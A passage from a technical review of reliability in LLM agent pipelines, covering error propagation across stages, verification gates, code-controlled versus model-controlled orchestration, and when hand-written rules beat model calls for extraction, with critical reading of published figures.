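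Retrying an action can also perform it twice. If a payment request times out, the payment may have gone through anyway, and a second request would then pay again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a wrapper that checks the state of the outside system before repeating a call. The wrapper significantly reduced duplicate actions in every setting tested. Ordinary success scores can miss these duplicates, because an agent may reach the right final state even after repeating an action.

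### Errors planted in a financial report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed known errors through a pipeline of four model stages. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns these into a short report, and a Reviewer checks whether the report contradicts itself. Each later stage receives only the previous stage's text, so the Reviewer never sees the filings.

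In one illustration, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates an 8.3 percent rise from the wrong figure, the Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the Reviewer calls the analysis well reasoned and approves it.

For the experiment, code inserted 346 errors into the Researcher's output across 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The errors became harder to detect in later stages. GPT-4o, judging without the filings, flagged 72.0 percent of them in the Researcher's output and 50.9 percent in the final report. The detection rate for code that compared numbers with reference values fell from 91.9 to 67.1 percent. Most of the decline came when the Analyst turned raw figures into calculations, since a reader can look up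 a cost but has to work backwards from a growth rate to the figures behind it.

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline.

| | No check | Check after the last stage | Code gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality, 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates worked well here, but they compared each number with the benchmark's reference values, and a company that already had those values wouldn't need a model to extract them. A more realistic gate could check that each extracted figure appears somewhere in the filing, which would catch an invented number but not one copied from the wrong row.

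The final check could flag an error, but there was no later stage to correct it and nothing sent the report back. The 2.3-point difference from no check at all therefore doesn't measure what a final check could do if it could restart the pipeline. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a pipeline verifies matters more than whether it does, but their comparison changed both the timing of the check and whether the errors it found could be corrected. The falling detection rates are better evidence for checking early, because they don't depend on what happens after detection.

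*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) reports a similar gap for pipelines that answer questions from retrieved documents. Checks at each stage cut error propagation by 82.1 percent, while detectors that looked only at the final output cut it by 18.5 percent. The two sets of checks also used different methods, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of timing either.

The lower quality rating is hard to interpret. The rater scored internal consistency without knowing the true figures, so a consistent report built on a false number could score well. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the false figure disappeared but the next stage did not insert the correct one, and the missing figure is a real defect in the report. However, the final check could not alter a report, yet the version with it scored 0.28 points higher than the version with no check. Since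 equivalent pipelines can differ by that much, the 0.51-point drop from 4.44 to 3.93 is an uncertain estimate of how much the gates reduced quality.

### Three gates that missed the same errors

Singh and Pawar also used the experiment to test a compounding formula. The first gate missed 24.6 percent of the planted errors, the second 48.3 percent and the third 89.3 percent. If the gates missed errors independently, the share that escaped all three would be

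0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

The measured survival rate was 16.2 percent. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference from the prediction to formatting, such as a gate failing to match "$71.2 billion" with "71.2B". Their figures suggest a broader explanation, that the three gates mostly missed the same errors. The first gate alone caught 75.4 percent of the errors, or about 261 of 346, and the other two together added about five. The remaining 23.1 percent escaped all three gates, more than twice the predicted share.

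The three gates ran the same code against the same reference values, so they usually misjudged the same numbers. The first gate had already caught most of what the second caught, and multiplying their miss rates counts those catches twice. To get closer to the multiplied figure, a builder would need gates that fail for different reasons, such as one that looks up each number in the source and another that tests whether the totals add up.

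Survival was lower than 23.1 percent because some errors disappeared even though no gate caught them. With no check, 39 percent of the planted errors were missing from the final report because later stages had omitted or replaced the figure. The measurement appears to be based on whether the false number itself is present, so it may also count an error as gone when the report has dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3 percent rise.

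### Can later stages repair earlier ones?

The basic formula assumes that errors are never corrected, but a later model may correct an earlier one's mistake. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, through chains of two or three models. They split each answer into single claims and tracked each claim from one model to the next. Of these transitions, 54.6 percent corrected or weakened an unsupported claim, and 7.3 percent made one worse. Another 15.2 percent deleted a claim or wrongly changed one that had been right.

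In the three-model chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so some of the improvement came from removing true statements along with false ones.

The order of the models weakens the case that later models repair earlier errors. The reported averages match only if GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third. The last model may write answers that score better on this measure regardless of what it receives.

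The set-up also made errors easier to repair than in the financial pipeline, because every model had the original question and all the earlier answers, and the topics were ones that models learn about in training. Models don't learn the contents of a particular company's invoice that way, so a reviewing stage can repair a wrong figure from an invoice only if it has the invoice. Including it uses more tokens but is a simple change.

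### Wrong rules and wrong readings

Code and models tend to fail in different patterns. Suppose a programmer types the BMI threshold in the drug-approval rule as 3 instead of 30. Every patient without diabetes who has failed step therapy now gets an approval, and a retry gives the same answer. The damage can be large, but one complaint may be enough to reveal the cause, and one edit fixes it for everyone. If the pipeline stored the fields for each case, a query will also list every patient affected.

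A model might misread "mother has T2DM" in one chart and correctly read "father is diabetic" in the next. The builder can't trace the error to a line of code. A change to the prompt may fix the first chart and break a third, so the builder has to test many charts to learn whether the change helped. The builder also has to reread the charts to find past errors.

These errors are also often plausible. When Singh and Pawar asked several models to find the planted errors without the filings, the models caught 71 to 98 percent of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86 percent of the altered dollar amounts. A ten-point jump in a margin looks odd, but a cost that is 20 percent too high can look like normal variation from year to year. Range checks in code can also miss plausible errors, as the A1C gate showed.

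*DeepEdu-F* (2026) examined 142 confirmed failures in a run of 500 tasks. Although the system tried to learn from its failures during the run, 81 percent of them were followed by at least one similar failure, and about half by five or more. The exact shares depend on how similar two error descriptions must be to count as a match. Recurring errors like these are good candidates for a gate in code because somebody can describe them. A gate written for one of the 27 failures with no later match would probably never catch another error.

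### What gets lost at a handoff

A stage can also do harm by leaving something out. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) measured this in 600 records of research agents that search the web and write up what they find. A search result counted as carried forward if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. In the 550 cases where a search returned one result, the agent carried it forward 57.1 percent of the time. When a search returned ten results, the agent carried forward about 35 percent of them.

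The losses counted in He include irrelevant pages, which an agent may have good reason to ignore. The 0.571 therefore measures what agents pass on, which shows how much a model stage filters, but not how often agents lose something they need. A gate that checks the figures in a summary won't detect a missing one unless it also has a list of the figures that should be there.

He uses the figure to estimate how much information is lost by adding layers to a system in which some agents summarise their findings for others. If every extra layer passes on 57.1 percent, one extra layer leaves 57 percent of what a single agent would have kept, two leave 33 percent and three leave 19 percent. Errors can also occur when instructions are passed down. From 1,012 records of multi-agent runs, He estimates that about one brief in sixteen produces work that misses what the first agent asked for, which lowers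 the share per layer to 53.6 percent. Both estimates go beyond their evidence, because the first applies a figure for search results to whole reports and the second relies mainly on one software framework.

Layers also help, because they limit how much material reaches the agent that writes the final answer. If each of 100 findings has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a single agent that reads them all has a 37 percent chance of reading no errors. If ten helpers each summarise ten findings, the main agent reads only ten items, and its chance rises to 90 percent by He's formula. This assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding, so the helpers would have to remove most of the errors in the findings they read.

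Code can avoid the loss at the handoff by passing on the whole list unchanged, as the loop over files did in Anthropic's example script. But the next model still has to read the whole list. In He's data, agents that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many.

### The "17-fold" error amplification

One widely quoted set of figures seems to show that the arrangement of agents can multiply errors many times over. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

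- independent agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs without comparing them;
- in a centralised team, a coordinating model hands out the work and checks what comes back;
- in a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other;
- a hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct exchange between agents.

Kim and Liu (2026) said that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. They defined amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result. These figures come from *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, their Google Research blog post about an early version of the study with 180 configurations.

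The latest version of the paper covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks and distinguishes two measures of error amplification. Task-level amplification is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Trace-level amplification is an estimate, based on the tokens in a run's record, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. In the table below, the third column is calculated from the success rates in the second.

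| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate relative to single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Failures could not have risen 17-fold, because the single agent failed 53 percent of the time and even a team that failed every time would have only 1.87 times that failure rate. Kim and colleagues put task-level amplification at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates give 0.98 to 1.18, so the effect is modest by either count. The trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance once their analysis controlled for the other coordination measures. Parts of the new version still describe the 17.2 as mistakes cascading to the final output, which helps explain why the older reading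 persists.

The kind of task mattered far more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, where agents can research revenue and costs separately, centralised teams scored 63.1 percent, compared with 34.9 percent for single agents. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, centralised teams scored 28.2 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for single agents. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although finding the recipe took a single lookup and every agent could already see the inventory.

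## What changes when code, not the model, decides the order of steps?

Whether code or the model picks the next step can affect how reliable a pipeline is, what it costs and how it handles unusual cases, even if the same model does the same reading and writing.

### The argument against sampled control flow

Qi and colleagues give the example of a model that loops over web pages, fetching one twice and skipping another. They argue that a model should never run such a loop. Models are good at work that has no single correct output, such as summarising a page. But loops, branches and stopping rules are correct only if they run exactly as specified, which programming languages already guarantee. When a model decides what to do next, it samples the decision from a probability distribution, like any other text it writes. Qi and colleagues call leaving these decisions to a model a "category error".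 A stronger model takes fewer wrong turns, but the risk of one still builds up over a long run.

They raise the same objection to the usual remedies. A schema can ensure that the model names a valid next step, but not that it names the right one. If the builder asks the model to review its work and try again, the model still decides whether to retry and when to stop. Written rules don't guarantee that a step will run either. One of their coding agents has instructions to run the linter, a program that looks for common coding mistakes, before every commit. A model may forget that rule halfway through a long task, whereas a script can run the linter every time.

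Code control can also shorten the prompt. A model that runs its own loop usually receives the whole history at every turn so that it can work out where it is in the task. In the design by Qi and colleagues, each model call receives only the chain of calls that led to it and a short summary of each finished branch. Prompt length then depends much more on how deeply the calls are nested than on how many steps the run has taken. However, the summaries can leave out something a later call needs.

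The main evidence is an agent that operates a computer through its screen, tested on part of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Code ran the loop, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the judgements inside it. With a limit of 15 steps, the agent completed 93.5 percent of tasks in the Chrome browser, 80.0 percent of tasks across several applications and all of the operating-system tasks. The public leaderboard's entry for the same model, with a limit of 100 steps, scored 78.5, 60.2 and 91.7 percent respectively. These differences are large, but the two agents probably differed in their prompts and tools as well as in what ran the loop.

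The paper's main comparison, 86.8 percent against 80.4 percent for the best rival, is less useful because the rival's figure probably includes other parts of the benchmark. No single weighting of the three categories produces both totals.

### Near-certain choices and unforeseen cases

A sampled choice can still be almost certain. The temperature formula gives a token that scores 10 points above its only alternative a 99.995 percent chance of selection at temperature 1. If the higher-scoring token is always the right one, a run with 50 such choices gets them all right 99.8 percent of the time.

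Errors inside the stages may matter far more than errors in choosing the next step. Suppose a model summarises each of the eight web pages correctly 95 percent of the time. With a perfect loop in code, all eight summaries are right in 66.3 percent of runs. If the model also makes eight decisions about what to do next, and gets each right 99.9 percent of the time, the figure falls only to 65.8 percent. At 98 percent per decision, it falls to 56.4 percent. The benefit of code therefore depends on how often the model chooses the wrong next step, which a builder can measure. Where skipping a step would be unacceptable, such as a fraud check before a payment, even a very rare failure may justify using code.

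Fixed code runs the steps as written, even if the programmer wrote the wrong ones. If one of the eight addresses now leads to a login page, the loop will pass the login text to the model and put a summary of it in the report. A model choosing the steps could notice the problem and look for another copy of the article. A programmer can add a branch for login pages, but only after anticipating them. For complex circuit design, *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) similarly argues that predefined steps suit only standardised tasks whose possible paths somebody can list in full.

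Qi and colleagues answer that a program can prompt a model to pick the next stage and then branch on the output. For an open-ended job, such as exploring code for security problems, the program can set a maximum number of steps and check when to stop, while the model chooses each step. This design is sensible, but the model is again sampling the next step, which they called a category error. Code controls only the available options and the limits. Qi and colleagues also accept that a model may be better at directing fully exploratory work, such as brainstorming, and limit their claim to jobs with a known structure.

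### Translating COBOL under both kinds of control

In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) had three models translate COBOL programs into Python, a job with a known structure. COBOL is a decades-old language that many banks and governments still depend on. The programs came from a standard COBOL test suite, averaged about 1,200 lines, and included tests that could check the translations.

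Both versions of the pipeline used the same models, prompts, tools and settings. Under fixed orchestration, code applied the model's edits and ran validation and tests in a set order, and the model did not control retries or when to stop. In the other version, the model chose which tools to use and in what order, how to repair failures and when to stop.

Lwin and Kumar ran each program repeatedly. They measured accuracy as the share of a program's tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original. A run is fully successful if the translation runs without errors and passes every test. They also averaged the accuracy of the worst tenth of runs.

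| Model | Orchestration | Mean accuracy | Fully successful runs | Accuracy in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed | 0.966 | 90.2% | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 91.8% | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Fixed | 0.969 | 91.0% | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 93.7% | 0.951 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Fixed | 0.961 | 87.2% | 0.943 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 0.958 | 90.6% | 0.934 |

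Mean accuracy was 0.002 to 0.005 higher when code decided the order of steps, and the worst runs were slightly better. But the share of fully successful runs was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the model decided it.

Both results can hold if model-controlled runs fail less often but match the original on fewer tests when they do fail. If every fully successful run has an accuracy of 1, the 9.8 percent of Claude runs that fell short under fixed orchestration account for the whole 0.034 shortfall in mean accuracy. Those runs lose an average of 0.034 / 0.098, or about 0.35, so the average failed run matches the original on about 65 percent of tests. Under model control, the same calculation gives 56 percent. The corresponding figures are 66 and 43 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 70 and 55 percent for Grok.

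One possible reason is that a model in control can keep repairing a program until everything passes, but does more damage when it can't find the fault. Lwin and Kumar did not test this explanation. They also don't report the number of repeated runs or any margins of error, so a difference of 0.002 could be due to chance, although all three models differ in the same direction.

For translating a program, the share of fully successful runs seems the more useful measure. Nobody would use a translated payroll program that matched the original on only 65 percent of tests, and the tests would reveal the failures. Mean accuracy and the worst runs matter more when partial results are useful or nobody can check the output.

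However, model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. With code in control, a team could use some of the saved tokens for a second run whenever the first one fails its tests. To match the success rates under model control, the second run would have to succeed on from 16 percent of the failures (for Claude) to 30 percent (for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). That seems achievable, although many of the failures may be on hard programs that would fail again.

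The dollar costs are less reliable than the ratio. For programs that read and write files in sequence, Lwin and Kumar report a cost of more than $140 per successful translation under model control and about $40 under fixed orchestration. Given their token counts, these costs would imply a price above $50 per million tokens, well over the list price of any of the three models.

Oddly, the translations pass more of the final tests than the original COBOL programs do: 9,006 under fixed orchestration and 8,986 under model control, compared with 8,886 for the originals. All 274 of the originals' failures are in the module that covers COBOL's debugging features, and the translations pass some of those tests. The COBOL compiler in the experiment may not have fully supported these features. Since a translation is supposed to behave like the original, passing a test that the original fails would count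 against it on the paper's accuracy measure.

The translations also have more passes in modules where the originals failed no tests, because the number of tests differs. The largest module has 4,369 tests for the originals and 4,407 for the translations made under fixed orchestration. Programs in this suite print their own test results, so a translation that repeats a check could print an extra pass. Lwin and Kumar don't explain the difference, and their totals don't match their rows, which add up to 9,084 and 9,029 passes. The 20-test lead for fixed orchestration in the printed totals is therefore weak evidence.

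### A coded blueprint for customer service

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a larger advantage for code. Their system turns an expert's procedure into a program, the "blueprint", which calls a model for limited tasks such as interpreting an error log. The model never decides which step comes next. For example, when a server has run out of memory, the blueprint checks the memory statistics and, if they show a problem, saves a copy of the memory and has it analysed.

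Qiu and colleagues tested the blueprint system on τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline and retail customers played by another model. The agent has to use a database and follow the company's written policies. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the blueprint system completed 77.0 percent of retail tasks and 56.0 percent of airline tasks on a single attempt. The same model scored 69.2 and 46.0 percent when it chose its own tool calls. They report averages of 67.7 percent for the blueprint system and 57.6 percent for the model alone, a lead of 10.1 points. But the plain average of 77.0 and 56.0 is 66.5, which cuts the lead to 8.9 points.

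Besides changing the order of steps, the blueprint added a "double-check" stage, in which code intercepts a proposed action and makes the model reconsider it against the rules. It also combined several small tools into larger ones, so a single call could process a whole return. In one retail task, this cut the number of tool calls from 11 to 2.

Qiu and colleagues tried to separate these effects by adding the parts one at a time. The coded structure raised the average by only 1.1 points, and the double-check stage added another 11.7. They describe every row of this test as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores in the first row are identical to GPT-4o's in their main results, and those in the second are identical to the older Claude 3 Sonnet's. If the rows mix models, neither gain is a reliable estimate. The τ-bench result supports using the parts together but doesn't show how much of the gain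 comes from fixing the order.

A later version of the paper compares the two systems on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, using Claude Sonnet 4 for both. The blueprint system solved 17 of 30 tasks (56.7 percent) and the model-directed agent solved 13 (43.3 percent). The blueprint system also averaged fewer steps, 16.6 against 22.3. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the blueprint system averaged 70.4 percent over three runs, which is hard to reconcile with 56.7. Both systems failed on experiments about plant growth and inheritance, where the agent has to discover something that no procedure written beforehand could anticipate.

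### Where choosing steps case by case helps

Many writers who favour fixed orchestration concede open-ended tasks to the model, but few have compared the two there. The clearest case comes from software repair, where agents overtook fixed pipelines. A 2026 comparison covers a wider range of work, though much of it isn't open-ended. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, wrote fixed workflows by hand for 19 tasks and compared them with an agent that planned its own steps using the same tools. They also tried a single model call with no tools. All three used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. These six tasks show how much the results varied:

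| Task | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, model-planned | Accuracy, single call | Cost per 100, fixed | Cost per 100, model-planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date puzzles | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.53 | $0.63 | $2.40 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | $0.13 | $0.29 |
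| Questions about financial reports | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Medical-records tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | $0.64 | $0.65 |

The fixed workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate across the study, but the model-planned agent beat them on all four puzzles in the table, with a substantial lead on dates. On shapes and penguins, a single call beat both, so dividing those tasks into steps seems to have hurt accuracy, whether code or the model ordered them. The researchers also refined the fixed workflows on practice examples over about six weeks, and a hastily written workflow might have done worse.

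Adding fixed steps doesn't necessarily improve a workflow. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) describes a question-answering workflow that searched once for every question. Adding a second search raised its score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 0.1625 to 0.1698 and nearly doubled the running time. Adding a verification step instead lowered the score. Some questions needed the extra work, but others could be answered after the first search. That is a good reason to choose steps case by case, which code can also do. It could use a bounded model call to check whether the evidence is sufficient and search again only when it isn't.

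### Programs that a model writes for a single run

Claude Code's scripts are one middle arrangement, in which a model writes a program that then fixes the order of steps. Anthropic offered the same arrangement for tool calls, under the name "programmatic tool calling", in its November 2025 announcement *Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*.

Anthropic's documentation page *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have kept to their budgets. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests each employee's expenses in turn, and thousands of entries accumulate in its context. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes one script that loops over all 20 employees. The script runs in an isolated container and pauses at each tool call until the application returns the result. It then compares the expenses with the limits, and the model receives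 only the names of the employees who overspent.

The saving depends on the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, the feature cut billed input tokens by about 38 percent without changing accuracy. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, scores were also unchanged, but costs rose by about 8 percent. Agents there make only one or two calls per turn, so a script has little to combine. Anthropic advises against the feature when the model has to think about each result before choosing the next call.

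The script will visit all 20 employees if its loop is right, but a model wrote that loop. Qi and colleagues object that a program can correctly carry out a bad plan. If the script treats missing expense records as zero, it will clear those employees, and the model will never see which records were missing. The feature also doesn't support Anthropic's strict mode for tool schemas, so the tools have to check their own inputs. But code can inspect a script before running it, which is harder when the model chooses each step as it goes. A new run may produce a different script, unless the builder saves and reuses one that works.

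Models may also need training to write such programs well. In *DynaFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model write a program for each question that divided the work among other model calls. They used 688 questions from six sets on mathematics, science and facts that require a web search. The untrained model's programs helped only on the search questions, where they also gave the model access to the web. On the other five sets combined, accuracy was 81 percent when the model answered directly and 74 percent when it had to write a program.

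Training on good examples raised accuracy with programs to 88.1 percent over all six sets, compared with 76.5 percent for a fixed workflow called AFlow. Most of that lead comes from the search questions, because AFlow had no web search. Without those questions, the scores are 90.0 and 88.5 percent. Li and colleagues also found faults in the programs the model learned from. In some, the main model stated its own guess as fact in its instructions to its helpers. Others gave a checker the answer to expect, or left out information that a later call needed.

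The strongest results for model-written programs come from inputs too long for a model to read at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a Python session and tell the model little more than the input's length and how it begins. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, split it up and call a model on each piece, often in a loop. It then sees a short extract of the output and writes more code, until it sets a final answer. Code therefore controls the order of steps within each script, and the model decides what to do after each script runs.

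One test required comparing almost every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly and 58.0 when it wrote code that called a smaller model on the pieces. The code made this improvement possible because a loop can launch thousands of comparisons that a model would never write out one by one.

Costs were less predictable. The median run was cheaper than reading the input directly, but difficulty finding an answer in some runs pushed the average cost above that of reading directly. Results also depended heavily on how the model first split up the problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 percent without this method and 50.6 percent with it, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. With added hints on how to divide the problems, its mathematics score rose to 32.0 and its overall score to 65.6.

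Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, keep the idea of splitting a long input but take the code away from the model. Their system has a small set of tested operations, such as splitting text, applying a model call to every piece and combining the results. A planner in code decides how to use them before the run starts. If it splits the text into k parts at each level, and the model can handle pieces of length τ, an input of length n needs

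d = ⌈log_k(n / τ)⌉

levels of splitting, where the brackets mean rounding up. A text of one million tokens, split ten ways at each level into pieces of 10,000 tokens, needs two levels and 100 model calls on the final pieces. The builder therefore knows beforehand that the run will end and roughly what it will cost.

The fixed operations beat model-written code in 29 of 36 combinations of model and task, and ran 3.3 to 4.1 times faster. They raised average accuracy by as much as 21.9 points for weak models and 18.6 for medium ones. Weak models probably gain partly because they no longer have to write working code. Zhang and colleagues found that one model's scripts often contained syntax errors, and that its results got worse when its helpers could write scripts too.

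## On a single step, when do rules do better than a model?

Even when code fixes the order of the stages, the builder must choose how each stage does its work. Suppose a stage must find the total on an invoice. A programmer can write rules by hand, often as regular expressions, which are patterns that match text such as the word "Total" followed by a number. Alternatively, the stage can call a model for every invoice, or a model can write the rules once and the stage can run them without calling the model again.

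Builders have the same options for stages that classify, route or score their input. Rules cost almost nothing to run, while a model call takes the least work to set up, so the choice depends mostly on accuracy and how often the stage runs.

### Invoices from hundreds of vendors

Trooskens and colleagues compared rules, model calls and model-written code on two tasks. The two lead authors work for XY.AI Labs, a company that automates such work, so they have an interest in the result.

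In their system, the builder describes the workflow in a specification file. A program selects tested templates for routine work such as database access and retries, and the model writes only the business logic, a function of 20 to 50 lines. The new code must pass four checks before deployment: a scan for security flaws, a check of syntax and types, a trial run in an isolated environment, and a comparison of its results with known correct answers. If the code fails a check, the model tries again with the error message in its prompt.

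One task was to extract key fields (such as the invoice number, date and total) and line items (the individual goods or services) from 5,680 scanned invoices. The invoices came from hundreds of vendors with different layouts, and the software that converted the scans to text had made mistakes. Every method that used a model used Claude Opus 4.5.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
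|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Direct model call | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |
| LangChain | 80.0% | 75.6% | 6.2 s |
| AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents | 77.8% | 78.9% | 13.7 s |
| Fixed code with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s (median) |

The model beat the regular expressions by 59.7 percentage points on key fields, though the paper's text mistakenly gives the gap as 80. The expressions did worst on amounts of money (9.2 percent correct) and customer names (10.1 percent). A regular expression can easily find an amount of money, but it has more trouble distinguishing the total from the subtotal, the tax and the unit prices, because telling them apart depends on the surrounding words and the layout.

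This baseline's strength is hard to judge because the paper describes it only as "pure regex" and doesn't say who wrote the expressions or how long they worked on them. A model may have written them, since the paper also lists them as a form of compiled AI. A company that gets most of its invoices from thirty suppliers could write separate rules for each supplier's layout, and would probably do much better than 20.3 percent. The experiment is good evidence against using one general set of patterns for hundreds of layouts, but it provides little evidence about rules written for a few known ones.

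Fixed code with bounded calls was as accurate on key fields as a direct call, so putting code around the model did not help it read them. On line items, the fixed code scored 5.9 points higher than the direct call. It made a separate call for each extraction step, checked the format of each answer and retried when the format was wrong. The smaller calls and retries could explain the gain even if code had not chosen the order of steps. AutoGen came within 1.5 points of the fixed code without using fixed code itself.

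The fixed code may also have been slower than its median time of 2.7 seconds suggests. Its mean was 10.3 seconds, because about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, and one took 183 seconds. The paper doesn't specify whether the 6.3 seconds for a direct call is a mean, but if it is, the fixed code was slower on average.

### Uniform notation and varied wording

Rules do much better when people write the same thing in the same way. In *Privacy-preserving augmentation of structured telehealth activity data in diabetes patients*, Wiesmüller, Kreiner and colleagues (2026) extracted details of physical exercise from German notes that patients in Austria had sent through a diabetes app. They wrote 54 patterns for types of activity and a few more for durations, distances and other numbers, then compared these with Mistral-7B, a small model that ran on their own computers. The comparison used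 1,000 notes from patients whose notes they had not used to write the patterns.

The patterns won on every item. They scored 0.92 for detecting durations, for example, and the model scored 0.67. These are F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of a method's findings that are right, with recall R, the share of the real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Patients nearly always wrote heart rates in the same form, such as "100-120 Puls", which a single pattern can match. The model often extracted information that wasn't in the notes. It inferred cycling from a note that read only "3, 7km–50min", and turned a distance of "6, 73 Km" into 673. The prompt had included examples of such notation and an instruction to extract only what the note stated.

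This was a weak model, so Wiesmüller and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, using the prompt they had tuned for Mistral. They used 100 synthetic notes because they could not send real ones to an outside company. Of the 24 notes that named a type of activity, the patterns found 22 and GPT-4.1 found 18. Five of GPT-4.1's six misses were housework or gardening, which the prompt's examples did not mention, so one more example might have closed most of the gap. The scores for deciding whether a note concerned exercise at all, 0.99 for the patterns and 0.68 for GPT-4.1, are not comparable, because the first was calculated as if 69 of the 100 notes concerned exercise and the second as if 33 did.

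Language models did better than rules on notes from five Japanese clinics. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had physicians read 622 notes about fevers and infections and write regular expressions to extract each item. On 151 other notes, the expressions averaged an F1 of 0.685, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 18 examples in its prompt, averaged 0.875. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that the team had trained on such notes scored 0.906, but its lead over Claude was too small to call a real difference.

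The models gained most on vaccination history and on the date when symptoms began, which doctors express in many ways. A doctor may write "yesterday morning", for instance, and the stage has to turn that into a date. This work can be split between a model, which recognises that the phrase describes the onset of symptoms, and code, which then subtracts a day from the date of the visit.

A single document can contain some items that suit rules and others that suit a model. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* compared a model with lists of key phrases on documents about medical devices. The lists classified a study as multi-site if its document contained a phrase such as "multiple hospitals" or "multicenter", so they would classify a study as single-site if its summary named three hospitals but used none of the phrases. *Automating clinical phenotyping using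 natural language processing* compared rules with GPT-4 on patients' clinical notes. The table combines some of these papers' results with those for the diabetes notes.

| Item | Measure | Rules | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, diabetes notes | F1 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Distance, diabetes notes | F1 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Type of activity, diabetes notes | F1 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Body part, device documents | Agreement with people | 88% | 83% |
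| Intended use, device documents | Agreement with people | 69% | 70% |
| Study at several sites, device documents | Agreement with people | 72% | 94% |
| Software features, device documents | Agreement with people | 37% | 76% |
| Age at diagnosis, clinical notes | Recall | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The rules did well on numbers with a unit and on things that usually have a name, such as a part of the body, although the 5-point lead on body parts is within the margin of error. They did badly on facts that could be worded in many ways or whose meaning depended on the rest of the document. GPT-4 had perfect recall on age at diagnosis, but its precision per patient was 0.11 lower than that of the rules.

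The amount of work behind the rules also varied. The researchers wrote the phrase lists for device documents from prior knowledge, so a few rounds of corrections might have improved them considerably. The rules for clinical notes took far longer. The rules for how a patient's disease behaves took an estimated two months of full-time work, and those for age at diagnosis took another two weeks, while the GPT-4 prompt took about a day. GPT-4 did about as well as the rules on disease behavior.

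Comparisons across separate studies are less useful. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review, reports an F-measure of 82 percent for an early rule-based system that extracted clinical actions from medical guidelines, and an accuracy of 29 to 40 percent for language models on complex items. But the systems did different tasks, so the scores can't show which method is better.

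### Sending a model only what the rules reject

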